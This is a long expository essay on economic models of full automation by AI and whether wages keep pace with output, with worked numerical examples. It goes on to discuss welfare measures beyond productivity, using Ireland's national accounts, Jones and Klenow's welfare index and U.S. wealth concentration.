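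## Automation of all the work that growth needs

As long as people do some of an economy's essential work, growth makes that work scarcer and raises its pay, so wages can recover after machines take over part of a job. But if machines can do all the work that growth needs, output per worker can rise without limit while wages stay the same.

### Work priced in compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) works out this limiting case. In its model, either people or computers can do each kind of work. A computer needs α units of computing power, or compute, to do what a person does in an hour. The value of α differs between kinds of work and is infinite for work that nobody knows how to automate.

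Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, since computers can control machines. It also covers therapy and nursing, where Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue unless the amount of it grows too, or its price rises without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it and its price does not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

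Machines eventually take over the bottleneck work, although people may keep doing some of it alongside them. The principle of comparative advantage, by which people should specialise in whatever they do relatively best, does not prevent this, because the number of people is fixed. If only people did some bottleneck work, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it became profitable to use compute for it as well.

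From then on, an hour of work is worth the compute it saves. A person who does something that would take a computer α units frees α units for other uses, so people and computers form a single pool of resources. With constant returns to scale, and leaving supplementary work aside,

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the workforce)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. In a competitive economy the wage is A times the compute needed to replace the worker, in whichever of the worker's possible tasks takes a computer the most. More compute raises output but changes neither of these numbers.

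A two-task economy illustrates the difference. Output is the square root of the product of office work and care work, a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of one half. The workforce is fixed, and one unit of compute can replace the whole workforce in any task that computers can do. The workforce is counted as 1, so output below is per worker.

| Compute | Output, only people can do care work | Wage | Labour share | Output, computers can do both | Wage | Labour share |
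|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.50 | 50% | 5 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 99 | 9.95 | 4.97 | 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 1% |

As long as care work needs people, the Cobb-Douglas link holds, and a rise in compute from 1 to 99 raises output per worker and the wage about tenfold. If computers can do both tasks, the same rise in compute raises output per worker fifty-fold, but the wage stays the same and the labour share falls from 50 to 1 per cent. If everybody then stopped working, output would fall by only 1 per cent, which explains the paper's title.

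Supplementary work that people still do cannot keep wages above the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, because firms would automate any work that paid more.

Labour's share of income tends to zero only if compute keeps growing far beyond the amount equivalent to the workforce. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would require 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute, which would take 16 to 23 years if compute doubled every year.

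Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that such growth will last. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. Better algorithms can substitute for hardware, but they too have theoretical limits. If compute in the example stopped growing at 9, labour would keep 10 per cent of output.

### Whether wages end up higher than before

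Restrepo proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it by imagining a zone without AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, move there and produce everything as people did before AGI. They make 1 per cent of the old output, all of which went to wages because the old economy had no compute. The rest of the economy loses output equal to 1 per cent of the new total wages. A competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so the move cannot raise total output, and the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

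The proof assumes that compute and people are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy, and wages can fall. Restrepo notes that total income from wages and land would still rise, which helps workers only if they own land.

The proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, whereas workers today already benefit from computers. In the two-task economy, a workforce without computers splits its time between the tasks and earns 0.50, the same wage as after full automation. But if computers become able to do care work only once compute has reached 99, the wage drops from 4.97 to 0.50 while output rises fivefold. Workers then lose everything they had gained from computers, even though the theorem still holds. Thompson and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether moving from today's partial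 automation to full automation would benefit workers.

The no-AGI argument extends to an economy that already has compute if the zone can rent as much compute per worker as people use now. Today's wages are then guaranteed only if the rental price of compute does not rise. In the example the price jumps from 0.05 to 0.50, because compute that had been accumulating in office work can now do care work too. As with partial automation, workers lose when new technology makes capital scarce.

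The path of wages therefore depends on whether the know-how or the compute comes first. If the know-how arrives early and compute is the constraint, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition, though pay for a particular skill dips as machines take over some of its tasks. If compute is plentiful and know-how is the constraint, a skill's pay drops suddenly when machines can do its last task.

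The final wage also depends on how much harder some tasks are to automate than others. If replacing the workforce in care work took 16 units of compute instead of one, people would do all of it until compute reached 16. The wage would rise from 0.50 to 2 and then stop rising.

Wages can keep growing after AI automates all the work that growth needs, if AI also does science. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology raises the value of compute and of people's work in the same proportion. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 3 and compute grows 15 per cent a year, technology and wages grow 5 per cent a year and output grows 20 per cent. The labour share still tends to zero, but workers become much richer.

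### Capital accumulation without new technology

In Restrepo's model, the know-how for full automation comes from outside the model. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) show how saving alone can drive labour's share of income towards zero. The technology to replace workers already exists in their model, but workers are cheaper at first. As households save, capital becomes plentiful and labour scarce, so wages rise until firms switch to robots.

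Whether this happens depends on whether robots can reproduce themselves. In an example by Ray and Mookherjee, making robots takes machines and work, and one unit of work yields at most two robots, however many machines are used. If each robot does half a unit of work or less, it does no more work than it took to make, so nobody builds robots and labour receives 50 per cent of income for ever. If each robot does 0.6 units, two robots do 1.2 units, so robots can multiply without people. The cost of robots then has a ceiling, which in this example also limits the wage, and the labour share tends to zero.

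The general result needs three more assumptions. Some households must be patient enough to keep saving. People must be unable to add to their skills without limit, as investors can add machines. And as people grow richer, they must not spend a growing share of their income on goods and services produced by human workers. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, since Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that rising incomes shift demand towards health care, education and entertainment. If people kept doing much of that work, it could sustain the labour share.

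Wages can keep rising even as labour's share of output falls towards zero. Ray and Mookherjee show that all wages rise without limit if people can always find work in which they are far better than robots, and if the cost of retraining has an upper bound. Suppose the labour share starts at 60 per cent, wages grow 1 per cent a year and output per worker grows 3 per cent. After a century, wages are 2.7 times as high, output per worker is 19 times as high, and the labour share is 8 per cent. A forecast that wages would grow as fast as output per worker would correctly predict a rise, but its figure for wages after a century would be seven times too high.

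### Wages that rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. Tasks in the model differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity limit that rises over time. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the simulations, and in any automated task one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

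With a fixed amount of capital, automation raises the wage at first because its productivity effect outweighs its displacement effect. As machines take over more tasks, the displacement effect becomes the larger of the two and the wage falls. If automation outpaces saving by enough, workers and capital become interchangeable at the margin and earn the same. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 per worker and a return of 0.16 per unit of capital. When the two become equal, both are 0.50, so the wage has fallen by 64 per cent and the return has roughly tripled.

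Some tasks may be too complex for machines at any given date, however far the limit rises. In that case the speed of automation decides what happens. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the formulas for the long run give these results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | positive |
| 9% | 18% | tends to zero |
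| 15% | 6% | tends to zero |
| More than 18% | none, after a fall to 0.50 | tends to zero |

For the third row, the paper gives a labour share of one, but wages grow more slowly than output, so the share must tend to zero. Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 per cent a year, because workers gain from each newly automated task and saving keeps up with the need for capital. Above that rate, capital is the constraint.

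If task complexity has a maximum, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three, while people still do some tasks that machines cannot. Output then grows 18 per cent a year. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, but start growing again around the ninth year, once capital has caught up with automation.

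A scarce resource that nobody can produce makes the outcome worse for workers. When 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even if some tasks always remain for people, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation, because each extra machine has fewer minerals to work with.

### Why theory does not settle the direction

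The 64 per cent fall in the wage depends heavily on the assumption that one unit of capital replaces one worker in every automated task. If it takes three units, the model can still match the same initial output, wage and return on capital, but the wage falls by only 35 per cent, to 0.91. If it takes nearly nine, the wage hardly falls at all.

The economist Philip Trammell raised a related objection in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Korinek and Suh choose which parameter to hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. Trammell argues that nothing justifies their choice over others that give a completely different wage.

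Trammell defines full automation as the ability of machines to produce everything by themselves, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same output. This almost certainly raises output and lowers the labour share. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall. When there is only one kind of capital and it becomes plentiful, the direction of wages depends on how well machines replace people and on returns to scale.

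| If all inputs double, output | Machines replace people imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages stop growing, at a high or low level |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

In the middle row, output is (√K + √L)², so machines can produce without people but are slightly more productive with them. With one unit of labour, increasing capital from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11, while the labour share falls from 50 to 9 per cent. The wage rises more than fivefold because of this small complementarity, and would not change if machines were perfect substitutes for people.

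Even if a robot can do a person's work with a little electricity, that person can still be hired at a decent wage unless robots crowd the economy, so that each one leaves less land or fewer materials for the others. People often conclude otherwise because they expect the electricity to be cheap, but Trammell points out that it will be expensive if it can do so much.

Many economists make the opposite mistake of assuming that more productive capital must help workers unless such crowding occurs. In Trammell's counterexample, one sector uses only capital and another uses capital and workers. If the first sector becomes more productive, investors move capital into it, which leaves workers with fewer tools. If capital's exponent in the second sector is one third, quadrupling the first sector's productivity halves the wage.

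Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. But in Korinek and Suh's example, a share of 10 per cent can be enough to lower wages in the long run. Once people and machines are interchangeable, a hundredfold increase in their combined number lowers the wage by 37 per cent if minerals and other technology stay the same.

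Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that ordinary physical capital may be the scarce factor at first, if AI systems multiply faster than buildings and equipment. That shortage would be temporary, unlike a shortage of land.

### If some essential work stays human

The wage in all these models depends on whether machines can do the last essential tasks, and several economists think machines will remain unable to do some of them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, points to physical work. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take computers far more computation than mathematics. Bara combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb-Douglas function. If machines can never do some essential part of the physical work, labour's share settles at the exponent on physical work, and wages again grow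 at the same rate as output per worker.

A very high but finite compute requirement for automating some work delays Restrepo's result but does not prevent it. In Bara's numerical example, cognitive and physical work each have an exponent of one half, physical work takes ten million times as much compute to automate as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share then stays at 50 per cent for eight decades. Output per worker and the wage both rise about 3,200-fold over those eight decades.

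After 92 years, automating physical work becomes worthwhile too, and the wage stops growing. Bara puts the labour share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives 17 per cent for that year and 1 per cent around year 115. If automating a task costs enough, anyone planning over a working lifetime can treat it as impossible.

Demand may also protect some work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle. They add that output could still keep rising if AI did enough of the other work. In Restrepo's terms, sport would then be supplementary, and the people who did it would not share in growth indefinitely. Work reserved for people keeps wages tied to output only if it is essential to growth.

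In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the strongest quantitative case for lasting bottlenecks. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so output depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. If machines did all software work, which is about 2 per cent of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 2 per cent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which is a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 per cent. The automated tasks would become almost free, and nearly all income would go to whatever was still scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

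Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures that differ only in whether and when machines take over the last few per cent of tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, so labour receives everything and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task after a finite time, the capital share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. In the third future, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the capital share stays near 36 per cent.

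Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether tasks that need human labour will last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI systems' work is the scarce human task, and suggests that people who can do it may earn more as AI output grows. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes instead that the data for every task eventually grow roughly in proportion to total data. Capital then becomes cheaper than labour for almost every task, and no positive labour share can last. The two papers differ over whether experience with some tasks helps machines learn the rest.

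Even if some tasks still require people, few people may be employed to do them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), machines take a job only when they can do all its core tasks. Suppose each job has ten core tasks, assigned at random. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, people still hold 65 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent they hold 10 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent they hold 1 per cent. Near full automation, total labour income shrinks as fast as the number of human jobs, so pay in the remaining jobs need not fall. Output per worker would soar because it counts only people with jobs. The average wage could soar too, even though most people would earn no wage.

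### Observations that would tell the models apart

Growth in output per worker is a poor test. Yango shows that automation raises output per worker whether or not it raises wages. When Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to the history of American business, the growth paths of their three futures are indistinguishable for 75 years. Other measurements could separate the models sooner:

| Measurement | If machines can do all the work growth needs | If some of it stays human |
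|---|---|---|
| Share of income going to compute as compute grows | Rises towards 100% | Levels off or falls |
| Average wage when compute doubles | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Human work in a new server or robot, counting suppliers | Tends to zero | Remains a substantial part of the cost |

The historical evidence so far is more consistent with weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. But they got the rate of automation by asking ChatGPT, and halving that rate removes most of their evidence that machines have improved much faster than people. A record of partial automation also cannot show whether machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

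Evidence from single occupations may come earlier. In Restrepo's model, workers in partly automated occupations can still earn a premium for the tasks that remain, but the premium vanishes once machines can do them all. His account of wages would gain support if pay fell towards the cost of running the AI in occupations that AI can fully perform, but held up in partly automated ones. This would not show that the whole economy was heading the same way, because workers could still move to bottleneck work elsewhere.

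In Korinek and Suh's collapse, wages would fall while the return on capital rose sharply and the economy grew very fast. Falling wages with slow growth would point to a different cause, such as employers' market power. A rising share of income for the owners of land, energy or minerals would be a sign of the crowding that makes wages fall in Trammell's table. Since the pandemic, the American labour share has fallen and the return on capital has risen, but higher profit margins would produce both, so neither change is enough yet to tell which model is right.

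## From pay to welfare: what output per worker leaves out

Even if typical pay kept up with output per worker, it would be only part of what people live on. Children, pensioners and people out of work earn no wages, and workers also rely on savings, public services and time off. Premise 5, that pay stands for welfare, leaves these out. To test it, economists need to find out how much of an hour's output reaches a country's people as income, and then how well they live on that income.

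### From an hour's output to income per person

The first step is another accounting identity:

net national income per person = output per hour × hours per worker × workers per person + net income from abroad − depreciation

The first three terms multiply to GDP per person. Net income from abroad and depreciation are also measured per person. Net income from abroad is what residents earn in other countries minus what foreigners earn in the home country. Three invented countries show how much income can differ from productivity.

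| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | $80 | $80 | $100 |
| Hours per worker in a year | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Workers per person | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GDP per person | $72,000 | $57,600 | $85,000 |
| Net income from abroad | 0 | +$2,400 | −$30,000 |
| Depreciation | −$12,000 | −$9,000 | −$15,000 |
| Net national income per person | $60,000 | $51,000 | $40,000 |

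Countries A and B are equally productive, but income per person is 15 per cent lower in B, mostly because its people work shorter hours. If they prefer long holidays to more money, they may be no worse off. Country C has the highest output per hour but the lowest income per person, because much of its output belongs to foreigners.

Ageing has a similar effect to shorter hours. If retirement cuts the share of people in work from 50 to 45 per cent, output per hour has to rise 11 per cent to keep GDP per person the same.

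Output per hour can also rise because people lose their jobs. Suppose 80 of an economy's 100 workers produce $60 an hour and the other 20 produce $20, so the average is $52. If ten of the less productive workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $55.56. Productivity has grown by 6.8 per cent, and if pay is always 60 per cent of output, so has average pay. But total output and total pay have both fallen by 3.8 per cent, nobody has had a pay rise, and ten people have no wage. If the ten find work again, productivity falls by 6.4 per cent, even though everybody is at least as well off as before.

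In an extreme case reported by Ireland's Central Statistics Office, output per hour in mining and quarrying rose by about 80 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, because output rose by only 12 per cent while hours fell by 38 per cent. The office publishes these changes as logarithms, which look smaller for large rises. The industry is tiny, but the same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. In the domestic sector, rising productivity within industries added 1.3 per cent to output per hour that quarter, and changes in the size of industries took away 1.2 per cent.

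### Ireland

Country C is a mild version of Ireland, where output per hour is more than two and a half times the EU average. According to the Central Statistics Office's *Productivity in Ireland 2024* (2026), an hour of work in Ireland produced €125.30 in 2025. It produced €507.30 in the sectors that foreign-owned multinationals dominate and €65.80 in the rest of the economy. By these figures, only about one hour in seven was worked in the multinational sector.

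The sector's output is so high because multinationals have moved patents, software and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries. Profits from customers worldwide then count as Irish output, although few people in Ireland helped earn them. Total output per hour rose 6.1 per cent in 2025, while output per hour in the domestic sector fell from €66.30 to €65.80. The quarterly figures, which use a different method, are more erratic. For the second quarter of 2026, the Central Statistics Office's *Productivity in Ireland Quarter 2 2026* (2026) recorded rises of 12 per cent in the multinational sector and 0.3 per cent in the domestic one.

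Little of the output of Ireland's multinational sector goes to workers. The Irish Times' *Workforce productivity in Irish economy falls by most in EU* (2025) gives a labour share of 10.2 per cent in that sector and 53.5 per cent in the domestic sector. Output per hour in 2023 was nearly seven times as high in the multinational sector as in the domestic sector, but these shares imply that hourly pay was only about 30 per cent higher.

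Ireland's Central Statistics Office therefore publishes modified gross national income, known as GNI star, which removes the largest distortions.

| Ireland, 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net income going abroad, mostly multinationals' profits | −172.4 |
| Gross national income | 430.0 |
| Depreciation of imported research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of foreign-owned companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
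| Depreciation of aircraft that Irish-based firms lease out | −10.3 |
| Modified gross national income | 334.0 |

The table includes depreciation rows because gross national income counts the money that firms set aside to replace worn-out assets. When the assets are patents or aircraft with foreign owners, Irish residents do not receive that money. The corporation tax that multinationals pay in Ireland stays in the modified figure because the Irish government can spend it.

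Modified income was 55.4 per cent of GDP in 2025. With about 5.5 million residents, that is roughly €61,000 a person, compared with €110,000 for GDP. From 2017 to 2025, after inflation, GDP grew 65 per cent, modified income 41 per cent and consumer spending 31 per cent. In 2023, GDP fell 3.3 per cent while modified income rose 6.1 per cent.

Even the GDP figures are uncertain. In March 2026 the Central Statistics Office estimated that GDP had grown 12.3 per cent in 2025, but later cut this to 8.0 per cent. Consumer spending grew 2.6 per cent.

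Comparisons with the rest of Europe lead to the same conclusion. *Actual individual consumption per capita in the EU*, from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, summarises Eurostat figures that put Ireland's GDP per person 138 per cent above the EU average in 2025, after adjusting for price levels. Consumption per person, including health care and schooling that governments pay for, was highest in Luxembourg, Germany and the Netherlands. The Dutch figure was 19 per cent above average, so Ireland's was no higher than that.

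Ireland is unusual, but it is the closest existing case to an economy in which output per hour rises sharply and labour receives a tenth of output. Its residents gain from the multinational sector mainly through wages and tax, because most owners live elsewhere. A country that relies on foreign-owned AI systems could be in a similar position.

### When a productivity measure does track welfare

Economists have worked out conditions under which national statistics do measure welfare. Martin Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, started from the question of why national product should include investment when consumption is what benefits people.

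Weitzman argued that investment makes later consumption possible, and that market prices give investment the right weight. Net national product is consumption plus net investment, meaning investment beyond what replaces worn-out capital. Weitzman proved that net national product equals the constant yearly consumption that would be worth as much as everything the economy will consume from now on.

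Suppose net product is 100, of which people consume 90 and invest 10, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The new capital adds 0.5 to next year's product, so if people go on investing a tenth, consumption grows 0.5 per cent a year. The present value of that consumption is 90 ÷ (0.05 − 0.005), or 2,000, the same as that of a constant 100 a year. Net product therefore equals the constant yearly consumption that is worth as much as the actual stream, but gross product, which might be 117 in this economy, is higher.

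The proof holds only if the economy is competitive, the interest rate is constant and all capital is counted. A country that extracts oil is running down an asset, yet most official accounts do not deduct this from net product. The proof also assumes that technology does not improve by itself. If such improvement raised consumption growth in the example from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, future consumption would be worth the same as a constant 150 a year, and net product of 100 would understate welfare by a third.

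In *Productivity and the Welfare of Nations* (2022), Susanto Basu, Luigi Pascali, Fabio Schiantarelli and Luis Serven show that, to a first approximation, current and future total factor productivity (TFP) and the capital stock per person summarise the welfare of a country's representative household. Output per worker is not one of these measures because the household must give up leisure or consumption to achieve some increases in output.

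Suppose a household works 10 per cent more hours and output rises 6 per cent as a result. If the household chooses its own hours, the pay for the last hour is just enough to make up for the lost leisure, so the household is hardly better off. TFP growth, which is output growth minus the part that comes from more labour and capital, is zero here.

More capital also requires somebody to consume less. When the country in the Solow example raises its saving rate from 8 to 18 per cent, consumption per worker falls from 1.84 to 1.64 in the first year. It eventually reaches 2.46, only 34 per cent above its original level, while output per worker rises by half. Better technology that raised output as much would not require the initial fall in consumption.

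Their result does not depend on competition between firms or on the type of production function, so it holds even if Cobb-Douglas fails. But the usual TFP figures need two corrections. In an open economy, output has to be measured as residents' consumption and investment plus government purchases, instead of as GDP. This would remove much of the Irish distortion. Wages and returns on capital also have to be measured after tax, because households respond to after-tax prices. If income tax is 30 per cent, the 10 per cent of extra hours in the example costs the household leisure worth only 4.2 per cent of output. The other 1.8 per cent is a real gain, as tax revenue that can pay for public services.

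Basu and colleagues applied this to a group of rich countries. Under what they considered realistic assumptions, Britain and Spain had the fastest welfare growth between 1985 and 2005, and the United States had the highest level.

Two assumptions limit what this measure can show about living standards. The first is that the household chooses its hours at the going wage, whereas someone who has lost a job usually wants more work than employers offer. The second is that there is only one household, so a dollar is worth the same whoever gets it, and the measure does not fall when workers lose income if owners of capital gain slightly more.

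Suppose two households each have $50,000 a year, and a change in technology leaves one with $20,000 and the other with $90,000. Average income rises 10 per cent. But if a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor, a common assumption, the first household's loss outweighs the second's gain, and the two together are as badly off as if each had taken a 15 per cent cut.

### Longer lives, leisure and inequality

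Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a welfare measure that includes inequality. They imagine a person who will live a whole life as a random member of some country's population, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. They then calculate the factor by which American consumption would have to be multiplied, in every year of life, for that person to be equally happy to live as a random American. If the factor is 0.9, welfare in the other country is 90 per cent of the American level.

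In its simplest version, the formula for the logarithm of this factor has four parts:

- the difference in the logarithm of average consumption
- the difference in the value of leisure
- minus half the difference in the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality
- the percentage difference in life expectancy, multiplied by the value of a year of life

In a country as rich as France, living 1 per cent longer raises welfare by roughly as much as consuming 4 or 5 per cent more.

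Jones and Klenow used household surveys from 13 countries and found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and GDP per person. The correlation is so high mainly because the sample includes countries as poor as Malawi and as rich as the United States. The median gap between a country's welfare and its GDP per person, both relative to the American level, was still about 35 per cent, and the gaps for France and South Africa were in opposite directions.

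| United States = 100 | France | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67.2 | 16.0 |
| Life expectancy | × 1.17 | × 0.57 |
| Share of income that people consume | × 0.86 | × 1.02 |
| Leisure | × 1.09 | × 1.06 |
| Inequality of consumption | × 1.11 | × 0.75 |
| Inequality of leisure | × 1.13 | × 0.99 |
| Welfare | 91.8 | 7.4 |

France had a lower GDP per person than the United States largely because its people worked less. Its output per hour was close to the American level at the time, so output per hour was a better guide to French welfare than GDP per person. It would not have been a better guide for South Africa, where early deaths and inequality account for nearly all of the gap between GDP per person and welfare.

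These results depend on the value assigned to a year of life. Jones and Klenow chose it to match estimates of what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying, and a lower value would shrink the largest adjustments. Their measure also leaves out crime, pollution and non-fatal ill health. But it has a clear advantage over output per worker when technology changes who earns what, because its inequality term would fall if the gains went to a few people.

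### Things people do not pay for

Output statistics value goods at their prices, so free services barely appear. Suppose somebody used to pay an accountant $300 to fill in a tax form and now does it with a free chatbot. The form still gets done, the person has $300 to spend on something else, and measured output initially falls.

To value such services, researchers ask people how much money they would need to give them up, and sometimes have a few participants actually do so. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, found that the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up online maps. These amounts total nearly $30,000, close to a typical American's whole income at the time. People clearly value these services, but they could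 not have paid nearly that much for them, so adding such figures to income would make little sense.

Estimates based on changes over time are smaller. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues calculated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the same approach to generative AI in an August 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. Users wanted about $98 on average to give it up for a month. Across 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with the roughly $7 billion that the leading AI companies earned in the United States from their generative AI products. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2026 put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

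The 2024 estimate was about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP. It is large relative to what people paid for AI but much too small to offset the 17 per cent gap between pay and productivity that the falling labour share has opened since 2000. But the benefits may be more evenly spread than wages, because anybody with a phone can use the free versions.

### When income moves from wages to capital

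If machines did all the work that growth needs, and labour's share of income tended to zero, output per worker would still be a useful measure of how much income there is to share. In the example based on Restrepo's model, output per worker ends up at 50 while the wage stays at 0.50. The other 49.5 goes to the owners of compute. A 10 per cent tax on their income, shared equally, would give each worker 4.95, almost ten times the wage. If the tax discouraged investment and only half as much compute was built, the payment would be about 2.45, still almost five times the wage.

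Full automation could make everybody richer, though markets alone would not ensure it. People without wages would depend on what they own and on what governments give them.

Wealth in the United States is concentrated in a small share of households. The Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances found that the wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three quarters of all wealth and the bottom half about 2 per cent, according to an EconoTimes report on Barr's November speech. The richest 1 per cent held about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion. A household needed $16.3 million in wealth to be in that group, while the median household had $215,000.

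Ownership of businesses is even more concentrated. Households between the middle and the top tenth held only 17 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half owned so little that the top tenth must have held roughly four fifths. Housing was a common asset for the middle group, and Barr noted that it had gained value more slowly than business equity.

Barr's July speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) used another Federal Reserve source, the Distributional Financial Accounts, which gives the top tenth 59 per cent of wealth and the bottom half less than 3 per cent. The top tenth's share is probably lower than in the survey partly because these accounts include the pensions that employers have promised, which the survey's measure of wealth leaves out. On either figure, wealth is more concentrated than income. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of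 households, a group twice the size of the top tenth, received 52 per cent of income.

Suppose $1,000 per household moved from wages to capital income, and this income were distributed like wealth in the survey. A household in the top tenth would receive about $7,500 of it on average, one in the next 40 per cent about $575, and one in the bottom half about $40. Average income would not change. The real split would probably be more unequal, because much middle-class wealth is in houses, which would not benefit directly from AI profits.

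In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026), Governor Barr described a possible "jobless boom", in which AI agents and robots replace much of the workforce while output soars. Society would then have to rethink the social safety net so that the gains did not go only to "a small group of capital holders and AI superstars". Barr considered a milder outcome more likely, with painful but fairly short disruption followed by higher real wages.

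Competition, like taxes and transfers, can spread the gains, since it turns profits into lower prices. At Yale in November, Barr said that wide competition could make AI cheap for small businesses, while dominance by a few developers could send much of the return to owners of capital (IANS, 2026). Barr added that competition had so far kept access relatively broad. Workers who own no shares would still benefit from cheaper AI through lower consumer prices or free services, though statisticians measure the value of free services poorly.

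### Other measures

Median hourly pay, net national income per person, and the consumption of the median household are three alternatives to output per worker that are in common use or could be measured with existing surveys. They differ most when pay and productivity have diverged. The table starts from an invented economy that produces 100 per person, where the median household lives on wages of 60 per person and spends them all. Output per hour then rises by half while hours stay the same. The table ignores depreciation.

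| Who gets the extra output | Median hourly pay | Net national income per person | Median consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, in proportion to present income | +50% | +50% | +50% |
| Owners of capital at home | 0 | +50% | 0 |
| Owners at home, but the government shares out half of it equally | 0 | +50% | +42% |
| Owners of capital abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Median hourly pay, with benefits, is the best of the three measures for judging whether typical workers share in productivity growth. But like output per hour, it covers only people in work, so it can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. It also leaves out taxes, transfers and income from savings. In the third row, someone relying on it would infer stagnation while most households were doing well.

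Net national income per person covers everybody and subtracts both depreciation and profits that go abroad. It is the closest published figure to Weitzman's measure, and most countries can produce it, whereas Ireland's modified version is of little use elsewhere. Even careful measures of the same economy can give different growth rates. In 2025, Irish net national income grew 6.2 per cent after inflation, while modified income grew 4.7 per cent. Because net national income per person is an average, it also cannot distinguish between the first three rows of the table.

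The third row, median consumption, differs from the second because it includes what people receive from the government and from their savings. It is steadier than income, since households save in good years and draw on savings in bad ones, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Surveys rely on households to remember or record what they spent, many people forget or decline to answer, and the results arrive long after the quarterly productivity figures. Households can also keep up their consumption for a while by borrowing. Unless the survey adds them in, the figure leaves out public health care and schooling, which matter most to poorer households. It also leaves out leisure and length of life, so a household that kept up its spending by taking a second job would appear as well off as before.
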